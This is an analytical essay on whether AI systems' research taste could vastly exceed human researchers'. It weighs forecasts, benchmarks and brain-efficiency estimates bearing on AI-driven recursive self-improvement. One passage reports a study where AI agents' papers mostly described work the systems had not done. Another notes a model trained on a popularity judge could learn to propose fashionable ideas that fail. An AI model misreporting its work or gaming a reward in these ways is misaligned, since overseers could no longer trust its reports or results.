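A SAR could have more ideas because there are so many copies of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that more thinking would improve research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and better thinking by a further factor of 1.5 to 5. They made these guesses in a calculation of the SAR's progress multiplier that they discarded as too high. The selection model gives a similar answer for quantity. If a workforce 900 times larger lengthens the list from 1,000 ideas to roughly a million, and forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, the chosen experiment becomes 2.6 times as valuable if the spread is 1, and 7 times as valuable if it is 2. This lends some support to their guess, though the agreement depends on invented inputs.

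Generating better ideas, unlike ranking them better, changes the list the researcher picks from. If every idea becomes ten times as valuable, so does the one the researcher picks, and the limit of N times no longer applies. Someone in 2015 who could perfectly rank a thousand adjustments to the LSTM would have found the best LSTM but missed the transformer, because it wasn't on the list. The model sets no limit on how much better the ideas could get, and there is no good evidence about how far this could go.

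Learning more from each experiment can also reduce the number of experiments needed far more than picking better ones can. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible causes explains why a model learns slowly. A team that checks them one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment instead ruled out half of the remaining causes, the team would need only ten, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. That is 50 times fewer experiments, without the team being any better at guessing the cause. With a million possible causes, it would need 25,000 times fewer.

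Good researchers already look for experiments like this, so the best human would gain much less than the team that checks causes one by one. The method also needs questions whose possible answers can be split cleanly into groups. This is a problem when testing many changes to a model by switching on half of them together, because their effects overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. With enough overlap, the half containing the best change can look worse than the other half.

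Drawing the wrong conclusion from an experiment can waste a lot of computing power. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for how much bigger to make a model, and how much more text to give it, as computing power grows. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla team showed that the rule called for too little text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake to models that were too small, a count that omitted some of the parameters, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length in every run. They estimate that correcting the rule gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale, more than all the small improvements to the transformer together. This assumes that companies were following the earlier rule, which for many models is unclear. A researcher who noticed the omitted parameters and the fixed warm-up in 2020 could have captured part of that gain two years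 early with a few extra runs. One case can't show how many such errors remain in published results, but it does show that very able people missed a large gain in experiments they had already designed and run.

### Does Amdahl's law limit the gain?

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an April 2025 blog post, uses Amdahl's law to argue against the forecast's very high progress multipliers, since the steps that AI cannot speed up would hold back the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that slow steps limit how many experiments a company finishes but not how much it gains from each, so choosing experiments N times as valuable still makes progress N times as fast.

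Critics accept that brilliant choices could make up for some slow steps, but they doubt that the speed-up could be so large. One objection is that AI gives little help with a few activities that make up 1% of the work, which limits the speed-up to 100 times. A defender of the forecast answered that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by definition does every part of the job 30 times faster, including that 1%, so the limit would be 3,000 times. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic conceded having misunderstood what a SAR is. The critic still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition.

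The reply's arithmetic is right, so slow tasks alone do not make a large multiplier impossible. But the reply does not show that experiments N times as valuable are available, and those experiments would also have to use no more computing power than the ones they replace. A full-sized training run may be a hundred times as informative as a small one but use a thousand times the computing power, in which case a company that switched to full-sized runs would make less progress. How far better judgement can substitute for computing power in experiments is a separate dispute, which the reply does not settle.

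The gains from different experiments also often overlap, so they don't fully add up. In the combined test by Gundlach and colleagues, the improvements together delivered only about two thirds of the sum of their separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. When a researcher always finds the most valuable remaining improvement, part of its gain will already have come from earlier improvements.

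A version of Amdahl's law also applies to the AI system that the researchers are improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose total computation is the sum of two necessary processes. If each accounts for half the computation, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Some components can also improve only a little. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress on the component that is easier to improve causes what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts improving the other component too.

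A researcher with excellent taste in every area would foresee the stall and move on to the other component. The problem is more serious for an AI whose taste is uneven, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect unevenness. They think AI will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. A new architecture produced most of the gain in the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at choosing experiments on the parts of the system that matter least.

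### Could taste make experiments unnecessary?

A more radical argument is that a researcher with enough taste would hardly need new experiments. The best researchers have brains almost the same size as those of researchers at the 90th percentile, with similar genes and similar amounts of experience, yet on this view they may learn ten times as much per experiment. If such small differences matter so much, minds that differ from ours a thousandfold in size, experience or design should include some with vastly better taste. A researcher at that level could infer from existing experiments most of what it needs to design the next system. If each doubling of taste also made the next one come sooner, the result would be a taste-only singularity, which the argument's proponent calls a "tastularity".

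The starting figure is high, at least for AI. On the AI Futures Project's curve, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th. The argument can still hold with a smaller figure, because even a twofold difference between nearly identical brains would be striking. But it shows only that taste is sensitive to small changes in a mind, not which larger changes would improve taste or how many improvements could be made in a row before they stopped working.

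The claim about existing experiments is partly convincing. Kaplan's rule shows that researchers can get a wrong answer from results that would have supported a better one. A company could also train AIs to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of past experiments, more than any human researcher could work through in a career, and score every prediction. The AIs could then skip the runs whose results they were sure of.

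But even perfect reasoning cannot extract an answer from results that do not contain it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules lead to nearly the same training efficiency at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and diverge only at larger ones. Performance at the tested sizes would therefore have given researchers little basis for choosing between the rules, but a few larger runs could have done so. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, which grows with scale, also has to be measured in larger runs. When two explanations predict the same results for every experiment so far but different results at the next scale up, someone has to run an experiment at that scale to tell which is right.

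The main reply to the argument is that researchers acquire taste, a feel for which experiments will be informative, by running experiments and seeing what happens. Much of it is specific to a field, so even excellent scientists need time to become useful in a new one. Instincts built on last year's questions also fit this year's less well. Textbooks, laboratory records and interviews with experts could give an AI a good start, but they describe research that has since moved on. To overtake the best researchers, the AI would need to see more experiments than they have, learn more from each one, or make up for weak instincts by thinking for much longer. Thinking longer probably brings quickly diminishing returns until new results come in.

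Faster progress per run makes a very high level of taste harder to sustain. Suppose an AI has ten times the taste of the best human and makes ten times the progress with the same number of runs. For each advance in the field, it has only a tenth as many runs to learn from as the human would. To keep its taste up to date, it has to learn ten times as much from each run. If its judgement improved but its ability to learn did not, its lead in taste would shrink as the field advanced.

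The reply still does not show that the ceiling is low. A human researcher follows only a small part of a company's experiments closely, while copies of an AI could learn from all of them. If AI systems also learned more from each example, they could develop taste from far fewer runs than people need. Both could happen even if the company ran no more experiments. The tastularity argument makes it plausible that a much better researcher would need far fewer experiments for the same progress, but the reply makes it very unlikely that it would need almost none.

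### When every researcher is a copy

The selection model assumes that a list of 1,000 ideas contains 1,000 different ideas. A company whose researchers are all copies of one AI might instead get the same few dozen ideas many times over. The copies would also tend to misjudge the same experiments in the same way, so there would be no one to point out the mistakes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes a penalty for this. For superhuman coders the penalty is mild, a factor between 0.8 and 1. For the SAR it is between 0.3 and 1 in one calculation and between about 0.25 and 0.95 in another, where their text and table differ slightly on the lower end. They describe this as a wild guess. A heavier penalty for research than for coding makes sense, because tests often catch bugs that every copy overlooked but can't reveal a promising direction that no copy proposed.

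A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared errors could limit the benefit of averaging many AIs' forecasts. Suppose a single AI's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the true value of experiments. If 100 such AIs made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would raise the correlation to 0.95, because most of the errors would cancel. If half of the error variance is shared by all of them, averaging raises it only to 0.40, and a million copies would do no better. In the selection model with a spread of 1, the independent group would choose experiments about 14 times as valuable as random ones, and the group with shared errors about 3.4 times. Shared errors therefore reduce the value of the chosen experiments by a factor of about four, the same as the heaviest penalty that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider.

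There is fairly good evidence that current models' ideas are too similar. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the ideas tend to cluster in narrow regions and suggests that this may be a structural property of the models that adding more agents would not fix. One likely cause is that repeated answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, while people in a group each know different things. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier work. As for errors, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research in which decision-makers who relied on the same system made systematically correlated mistakes.

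Asking a model to be more original does not reliably make its ideas more diverse. In a study of new product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), one AI agent reworked a pool of ideas to make them bolder, and the ideas became much more similar. More eccentric prompts moved ideas further from those of humans, but the ideas still clustered together. Other interventions narrowed the diversity gap between AI and human ideas, especially when people guided the exploration of the problem, but humans working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. For research ideas, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that larger groups of agents, longer discussions and more varied personas all increased diversity. However, only GPT-4, another language model, rated the ideas' quality, and it may share the agents' preferences.

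*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents get better results when their ideas are more varied. It used MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which an agent can win a medal by scoring well enough against the human entrants. Each agent drafts up to five initial ideas before improving its solution. The researchers measured how varied these ideas were by the types of model the agent planned to train. Across 11,000 attempts, agents with more varied plans won more medals. This could be because better language models both have more varied ideas and write better code, and the stronger and weaker models did form two separate clusters.

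They therefore ran a controlled experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, with ten repetitions and two search methods. They compared the normal instructions, which encouraged variety, with altered ones that asked for similar ideas. The altered instructions reduced variety, raising the share of tasks in which the agents planned no more than two types of model from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with the other.

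This is the best evidence so far that a lack of variety harms AI research agents, but the experiment changed more than variety. The normal instructions also told the agents to start with a simple idea and work up to advanced ones, and the researchers removed that guidance along with the encouragement to vary. The agents may have lost some medals because they missed advanced ideas, not because their ideas were less varied. The experiment also made agents less varied than usual, so it doesn't show how much they would gain from becoming more varied. In a competition with a known type of solution, variety mostly protects against a first idea that fails, but in open-ended research it might determine whether anyone thinks of the right approach.

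More original ideas may also be harder to carry out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems that propose research. Those built into complete "AI scientists" had the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, had the least original ideas. The paper's own system, which builds proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier research, had more feasible ideas than a rival agent and was about as original, so agents can make their ideas more feasible without making them less original.

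Instead of relying on identical copies, a company could train several models on different data, or let copies specialise and gain different experience, although separate training uses computing power that could have gone into experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also require a SAR to have enough breadth to match top researchers with complementary skills, so a system whose copies all thought like one brilliant person would not qualify. Even the heaviest penalty, a factor of four, is small next to a ceiling of 1,000. But it is larger than the 2.5-fold gain over the best human that perfect foresight would bring in the selection model with a spread of 1. A company of identical AIs that judged each idea perfectly could therefore still choose worse experiments than a varied team of the best people, if the right ideas never reached its list.

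## How well do today's AI systems judge research?

In a company of identical AIs, every decision would rest on one model's judgement. Over the past year, researchers have tested how well today's models judge research. The best models do little better than chance on some tests and beat human experts on others, partly because the tests define a right answer differently. Some compare a model's choices with experts' opinions, some with citations or later publications, and some with the results of experiments. Opinions and citations are human judgements, so only experiments could show that a model judges better than any human.

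### Agreeing with experts

Some research proposals concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can check them against results. Anthropic argues that human judgement has to serve as the standard for such work. For *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

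Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when the first researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal in 77% of the pairs. The researchers who judged the proposals had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so 77% is a competent researcher's score rather than that of the best in the field.

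The 19 models in the test came out between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, and scored between about 41% and 60%. Newer models did not do consistently better. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, but the other 18, including Anthropic's later Opus 5, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even Fable 5's score could be luck. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses has about a one in forty chance of scoring above 60%, so if all 19 were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 40%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of real judgement.

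Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they had been warned not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

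This test could hardly show that a model has far better taste than the researchers. Suppose the researcher who sets the answer and the one who checks it are equally good and make independent mistakes. To agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, because the rest of the set answers are wrong. That is only ten percentage points above a competent researcher's score. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, a perfect judge could score below them.

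Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a comparison that comes closer to using results. Anthropic picked out moments when its researchers had gone off course while working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. There were 129 such moments, according to the newsletter essay *The Capitalist's Conscience*. The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 51% of them and the step from Mythos Preview (April 2026) in 64%.

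These figures do not show that Claude has overtaken the researchers, because every comparison starts from a human mistake. If a researcher and an equally good colleague each went wrong at one moment in five, independently of each other, the colleague would choose well at 80% of the moments where the researcher had gone wrong. With ties counted as half, the colleague would score 90%. A real colleague of equal skill would score lower, because the chosen moments were probably hard for everyone, but still well above 50%. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement, since both models faced the same moments, though one Claude may also favour the steps another Claude would take.

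Models do much better at criticising finished work. A Harvard study, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred Claude's review 87% of the time. Finding faults in a manuscript is easier than choosing a project, because the reviewer already has the results.

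### Predicting what a field will value

Citations reflect the judgement of a whole field, and they exist for millions of papers. In a small benchmark from late 2025, models had to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly when they saw only a summary of each paper's idea. The correlation between Gemini's ranking and the true one rose to about 0.5 when it read the introductions and methods, which often contain hints about how well an idea worked.

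In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training a model for the task. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and rewarded the model for picking the more-cited paper. In the final test, the model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the more-cited paper both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

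The task is easier than ranking 38 papers on one subject, because the pairs leave out close calls and a paper's topic is a good predictor of its popularity. In one example, the trained model correctly picked a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay useful for longer. A good researcher would consider this too, but it doesn't show whether the method works.

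Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. It produces several ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After this training, the model's ideas won more often against the original model's. However, the reward depends on an AI's prediction of which ideas will become popular, so a model trained this way could learn to propose fashionable ideas that fail.

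In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and checked how closely more than 90,000 proposals matched what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models did about as well as the human communities on broad directions but far worse on concrete approaches. This is useful evidence that models are still weak at the detailed part of planning research. But a model that proposed something better than what the field did would also score poorly, just as a proposal for the transformer would have if it had come several years too early.

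### Predicting the results of experiments

A model's prediction about an experiment can be checked by running the experiment, without relying on anyone's taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models read about two competing ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when an agent looked up relevant papers for them.

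Today's models do better, at least on easier questions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 288 ideas for changing the solutions to eight old machine-learning competitions. Language models proposed the ideas, half of them meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The five models were given the existing code, its score and the idea, and predicted the new score. Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real changes in score. All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. This matters for research taste because the rare large improvements are most worth finding.

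Bansal and colleagues tested no humans, so a correlation of 0.7 does not show whether the models are better or worse than experts. Including ideas meant to hurt performance probably made the task easier than choosing among ideas that all look promising. Accuracy varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in a competition on toxic comments and 39% in one on dog breeds.

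Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much seeing earlier experiments helps a model judge new ones. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, most of them on training small language models. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. Opus 5 ranked new experiments by their expected gain. In five of the settings, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking when it saw no records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 when it saw records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison.

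Experience helped more than reasoning ability. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, the weakest model with records of past results ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest level raised the correlation to 0.89. This supports the view that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out. It also shows that an AI can acquire some taste by reading a few hundred results, including results from a different project.

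These correlations roughly indicate how much better choosing from a list could get. In the selection model with 1,000 candidate experiments, a researcher whose forecasts correlate at 0.7 to 0.8 with the truth already gets most of the benefit. With perfect foresight, the researcher would pick experiments about twice as valuable (1.6 to 2.5 times, depending on how unequal the ideas are in value). The true figure is probably higher, because real research ideas are harder to predict than changes to a known recipe.

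Progress on raw prediction has been gradual. In Jaffe and Sherburn's prediction test, models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, they would have closed 90% of that gap by October 2030.

Forecasting is harder when the model must also propose the experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted whether each would reach a preset threshold, and ranked them before running any. The agents were weak at judging their own proposals. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas, so simple bias may not be the reason.

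### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment tests more of research taste than prediction does. In it, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. They compare two attempts by how much computing power each needed to reach the final score of the weaker one. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach that score and the model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

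This test can detect taste above the human level, but at first the expert's best score limits what it can measure. A model that beats that score gets credit for how early it did so, but not for how far it exceeds the score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5 instead of the expert and convert the result into human units. They can repeat this with stronger models until the tasks leave no room for improvement.

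Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat the human baseline on average, but not by reading results more carefully. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while humans usually changed one thing at a time. A model that learned the humans' habits might improve considerably without having better ideas.

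The lead does not come from originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 final submissions by 18 models by how novel they were. Most tuned a standard method or combined published ones, some changed a published component, and none contained a newly invented one. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs also found no inventions. But the human experts did not invent anything either, and 40 hours on one chip is probably too little for either side to try. The experiment therefore shows that a model can beat experts at improving known methods, but not whether it could invent something as important as the transformer.

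The tasks also gave researchers a quick and reliable score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the eight tasks, so the models had to decide how to measure progress. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version, so their results might have fallen as much. Still, much of the work at AI companies has no such score, and choosing what to measure is part of research taste.

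However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost only $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in wages. More thinking also seems to help. Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort and 1.29 at its highest. Making it think for longer between experiments raised the multiplier by a further factor of 1.38, although that gain could be due to chance. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that more thinking would multiply taste by 2 to 8 looks reasonable at the lower end.

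### Whole research projects

A complete project tests judgement and execution together, so failures are harder to interpret. In one Anthropic project, agents based on Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with help only from a weaker one. The measure of progress was the share of the strong model's lost performance that a method recovers. According to the wiki page *anthropic recursive self improvement*, the agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week.

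The agents proposed their own experiments, so they did more than code quickly. But humans had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents probably had many more hours than the two researchers. The agents' method also failed to carry over to production-scale models. An agent that can test hundreds of ideas against a fixed score needs less judgement than one that has to decide which score matters, or which gains will carry over to a larger model.

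When people set the problem but not the method, agents often fail at the last part of research taste, drawing correct conclusions. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers free of such violations. The exact numbers are doubtful because an AI judge assessed the papers, and human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. But even if agents misreported their experiments half as often as this test found, a company could not rely on them for research.

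Agents with more freedom tend to choose modest questions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents spent 12 weeks on research, much of it about language models. Humans chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The rigour scores may be too high, because the experiment also showed that reviewers who read only the text missed errors in the code.

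The same split appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. AI companies seem to act as if models have the same weakness in AI research. *rTaste* cites an assessment of four leading companies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

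### How fast taste is improving, and how far it could go

Of these tests, only Jaffe and Sherburn's uses experimental results to compare models from several years with human researchers. They report both the compute multiplier and a performance multiplier, which compares the quality of the final result regardless of how soon the model reached it.

| Model | Released | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
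|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Best human attempt | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two can grow at different rates because improvements become harder to find late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The compute multiplier is closer to research taste as Kokotajlo and Lifland use the term, but a company that wants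 to know how much better its next model will be should look at both.

If the compute multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would reach 1,000 in a little over two years, but the data don't show that it could. If it instead followed an S-curve that levels off at 10, it would still be growing at 77% of its early rate at a multiplier of 2.3. The doubling time would have lengthened only from 3 months to 3.9, which is well inside the confidence interval. A ceiling of 10 therefore fits the measurements about as well as a ceiling of 1,000.

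On short tasks with a clear score, models went from about a quarter of the best expert's efficiency to about twice it in nine months. This trend shows how fast models improved on these tasks, but it gives almost no evidence of how high the ceiling is. The two curves would visibly separate at around five times the best expert's efficiency, where the one with a ceiling of ten times would be doubling only every six months. At the current pace, models would get there within about half a year. Even then, a slowdown could mean that the eight tasks had little room left for improvement, rather than that research taste had reached its limit.

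## Which limits of the human brain could an AI escape?

Trends in test scores cannot show how high the ceiling is, so some forecasters look for faults in the brain that a better-designed mind would not have. Kokotajlo and Lifland proposed this approach but gave no figures. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, provided figures in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models how far software could improve after AI systems take over AI research.

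The estimate starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Forethought assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), or 10²⁴ operations in total. The rate is uncertain, with published estimates ranging from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Forethought then lists seven ways a learner could get more out of the same computation. A gain of ten means the improved learner does as well as a brain with ten times the computation.

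| Limit on human learning | Possible gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | A rule measured on language models |
| Little of the data is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | The number of hours people can study |
| Poor presentation of the data | 3 to 300 times | A guess |
| Physical constraints on the brain's algorithms | 3 to 100 times | Known constraints, guessed effect |
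| No person has all the best genes | 3 to 10 times | Measured differences, extrapolated far beyond them |
| Learning rules that evolution did not find | 3 to 30 times | A guess |
| Coordination through language | 3 to 10 times | Known slowness of language, guessed effect |

The lower figures multiply to 7,290, or nearly four orders of magnitude, and the upper ones to 9 × 10¹³, or nearly 14. Forethought considers 14 extremely high and suspects that some gains are counted more than once, so it lowers the upper estimate to 10. It then adds 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap between AI training and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16.

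The cut from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude is a judgement, but some cut is reasonable because the total would reach 14 only if all seven gains were at the top of their ranges. If the gains were independent and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2. The same reasoning would raise the bottom of the range above 4. However, the same people made all seven guesses, so if one is too high, the others may be too.

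Past gains in training efficiency give some reason for doubt. Forethought points out that Epoch AI measured a hundredfold gain over three years for models as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and reported nothing much larger over any period. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a larger gain of 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023, but that is still below the lowest total on this list.

### Is the brain undertrained?

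The largest gain on the list comes from the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text, which calls for about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. If a brain's synapses are its parameters, it has about 10¹⁴ of them. Forethought counts one data point a second, or 10⁹ in 30 years, which is one for every 100,000 synapses. At that rate, a person would need 63 million years of learning to satisfy the rule.

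Forethought concludes that, if the rule held for brains, a better-balanced network could match one with four to five orders of magnitude less computation. We can check this with the formula behind the rule, in a version that Epoch AI corrected in 2024:

prediction error = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.82 is the error from the part of the text that no model could predict. With the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.06, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from a shortage of data. A network with 290 million parameters and 7 billion data points would have the same error. Computation is proportional to N × D, so this network would need 49,000 times less computation, in line with Forethought's figure.

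But this result also shows that the formula can't apply to brains as it stands. A network of that size would be a fifth the size of GPT-2, and a single H100 chip could train it in about nine hours. Nobody thinks it would match an educated adult. A human brain must therefore learn much more from a second of experience than a language model learns from a token of text, and the saving depends heavily on how much more.

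| What counts as one data point | Data points in 30 years | Saving from better balance |
|---|---|---|
| A second of experience | 10⁹ | 49,000 times |
| A tenth of a second | 10¹⁰ | 4,600 times |
| A thousandth of a second | 10¹² | 50 times |
| One bit of compressed sensory input | 10¹⁵ | None |

The second row uses the estimate from Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that humans think at about ten tokens a second. The last row assumes that the senses supply a million bits a second, but most of those bits repeat what the brain already knows, so it surely overstates the useful data. Forethought's range of 10 to 100,000 covers most of these possibilities.

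The exponents could also be wrong for brains. DeepMind's researchers fitted the rule to transformers with at most 16 billion parameters, trained on text. They were also trying to minimize the compute needed to train a model, while evolution had other constraints. Gaining experience takes years of an animal's life and risks getting it eaten, but an extra synapse uses only a little energy. When data are that hard to get, it makes sense to train a very large network on little data.

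Cannell sees the brain as strong evidence that Chinchilla's balance between network size and training data is only one of several that work. He estimates that roughly the same amount of computing can train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundred times smaller for much longer. GPT-4 was trained the second way, on what may have been a thousand lifetimes of data. In 2023 he thought it knew far more than any person but lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems.

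Escaping this limit may do little for research taste. The balanced network saves computation by being smaller, but it needs seven times as much data as the brain. A researcher has plenty of time to think between experiments but few results to think about. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so the brain's supposedly wasteful balance may be the right one for research. Longer training would improve taste mainly where there are enough records of past experiments to learn from.

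The factor of 49,000 also measures how much less computation would achieve the same result, whereas Forethought's total measures how much better the result could be with the same computation. By the formula, a balanced network with the brain's computation would do as well as a brain-sized network trained on about 210 lifetimes of data. The gain is therefore a factor of about 210, or 2.3 orders of magnitude instead of nearly five.

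### Better lessons

Much of what people learn has nothing to do with their jobs. Forethought gives the example of a machine learning expert, who can spend at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant study, while an AI could spend 24. That accounts for a factor of 3, and time spent on poetry or history raises it towards 10. This is about right, since someone who had studied AI for eight hours a day over ten of their first thirty years would have spent a ninth of that time on it. But people also use those years to learn language, arithmetic and how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. An AI would need to learn some of this too, so not all of the remaining time is wasted.

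The estimate for data quality is much less well supported. Forethought observes that people learn faster when an outstanding communicator has organised the material, and suggests that AIs could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations by systems more skilled than any human. It estimates a gain of at least 3 times and possibly 300 times.

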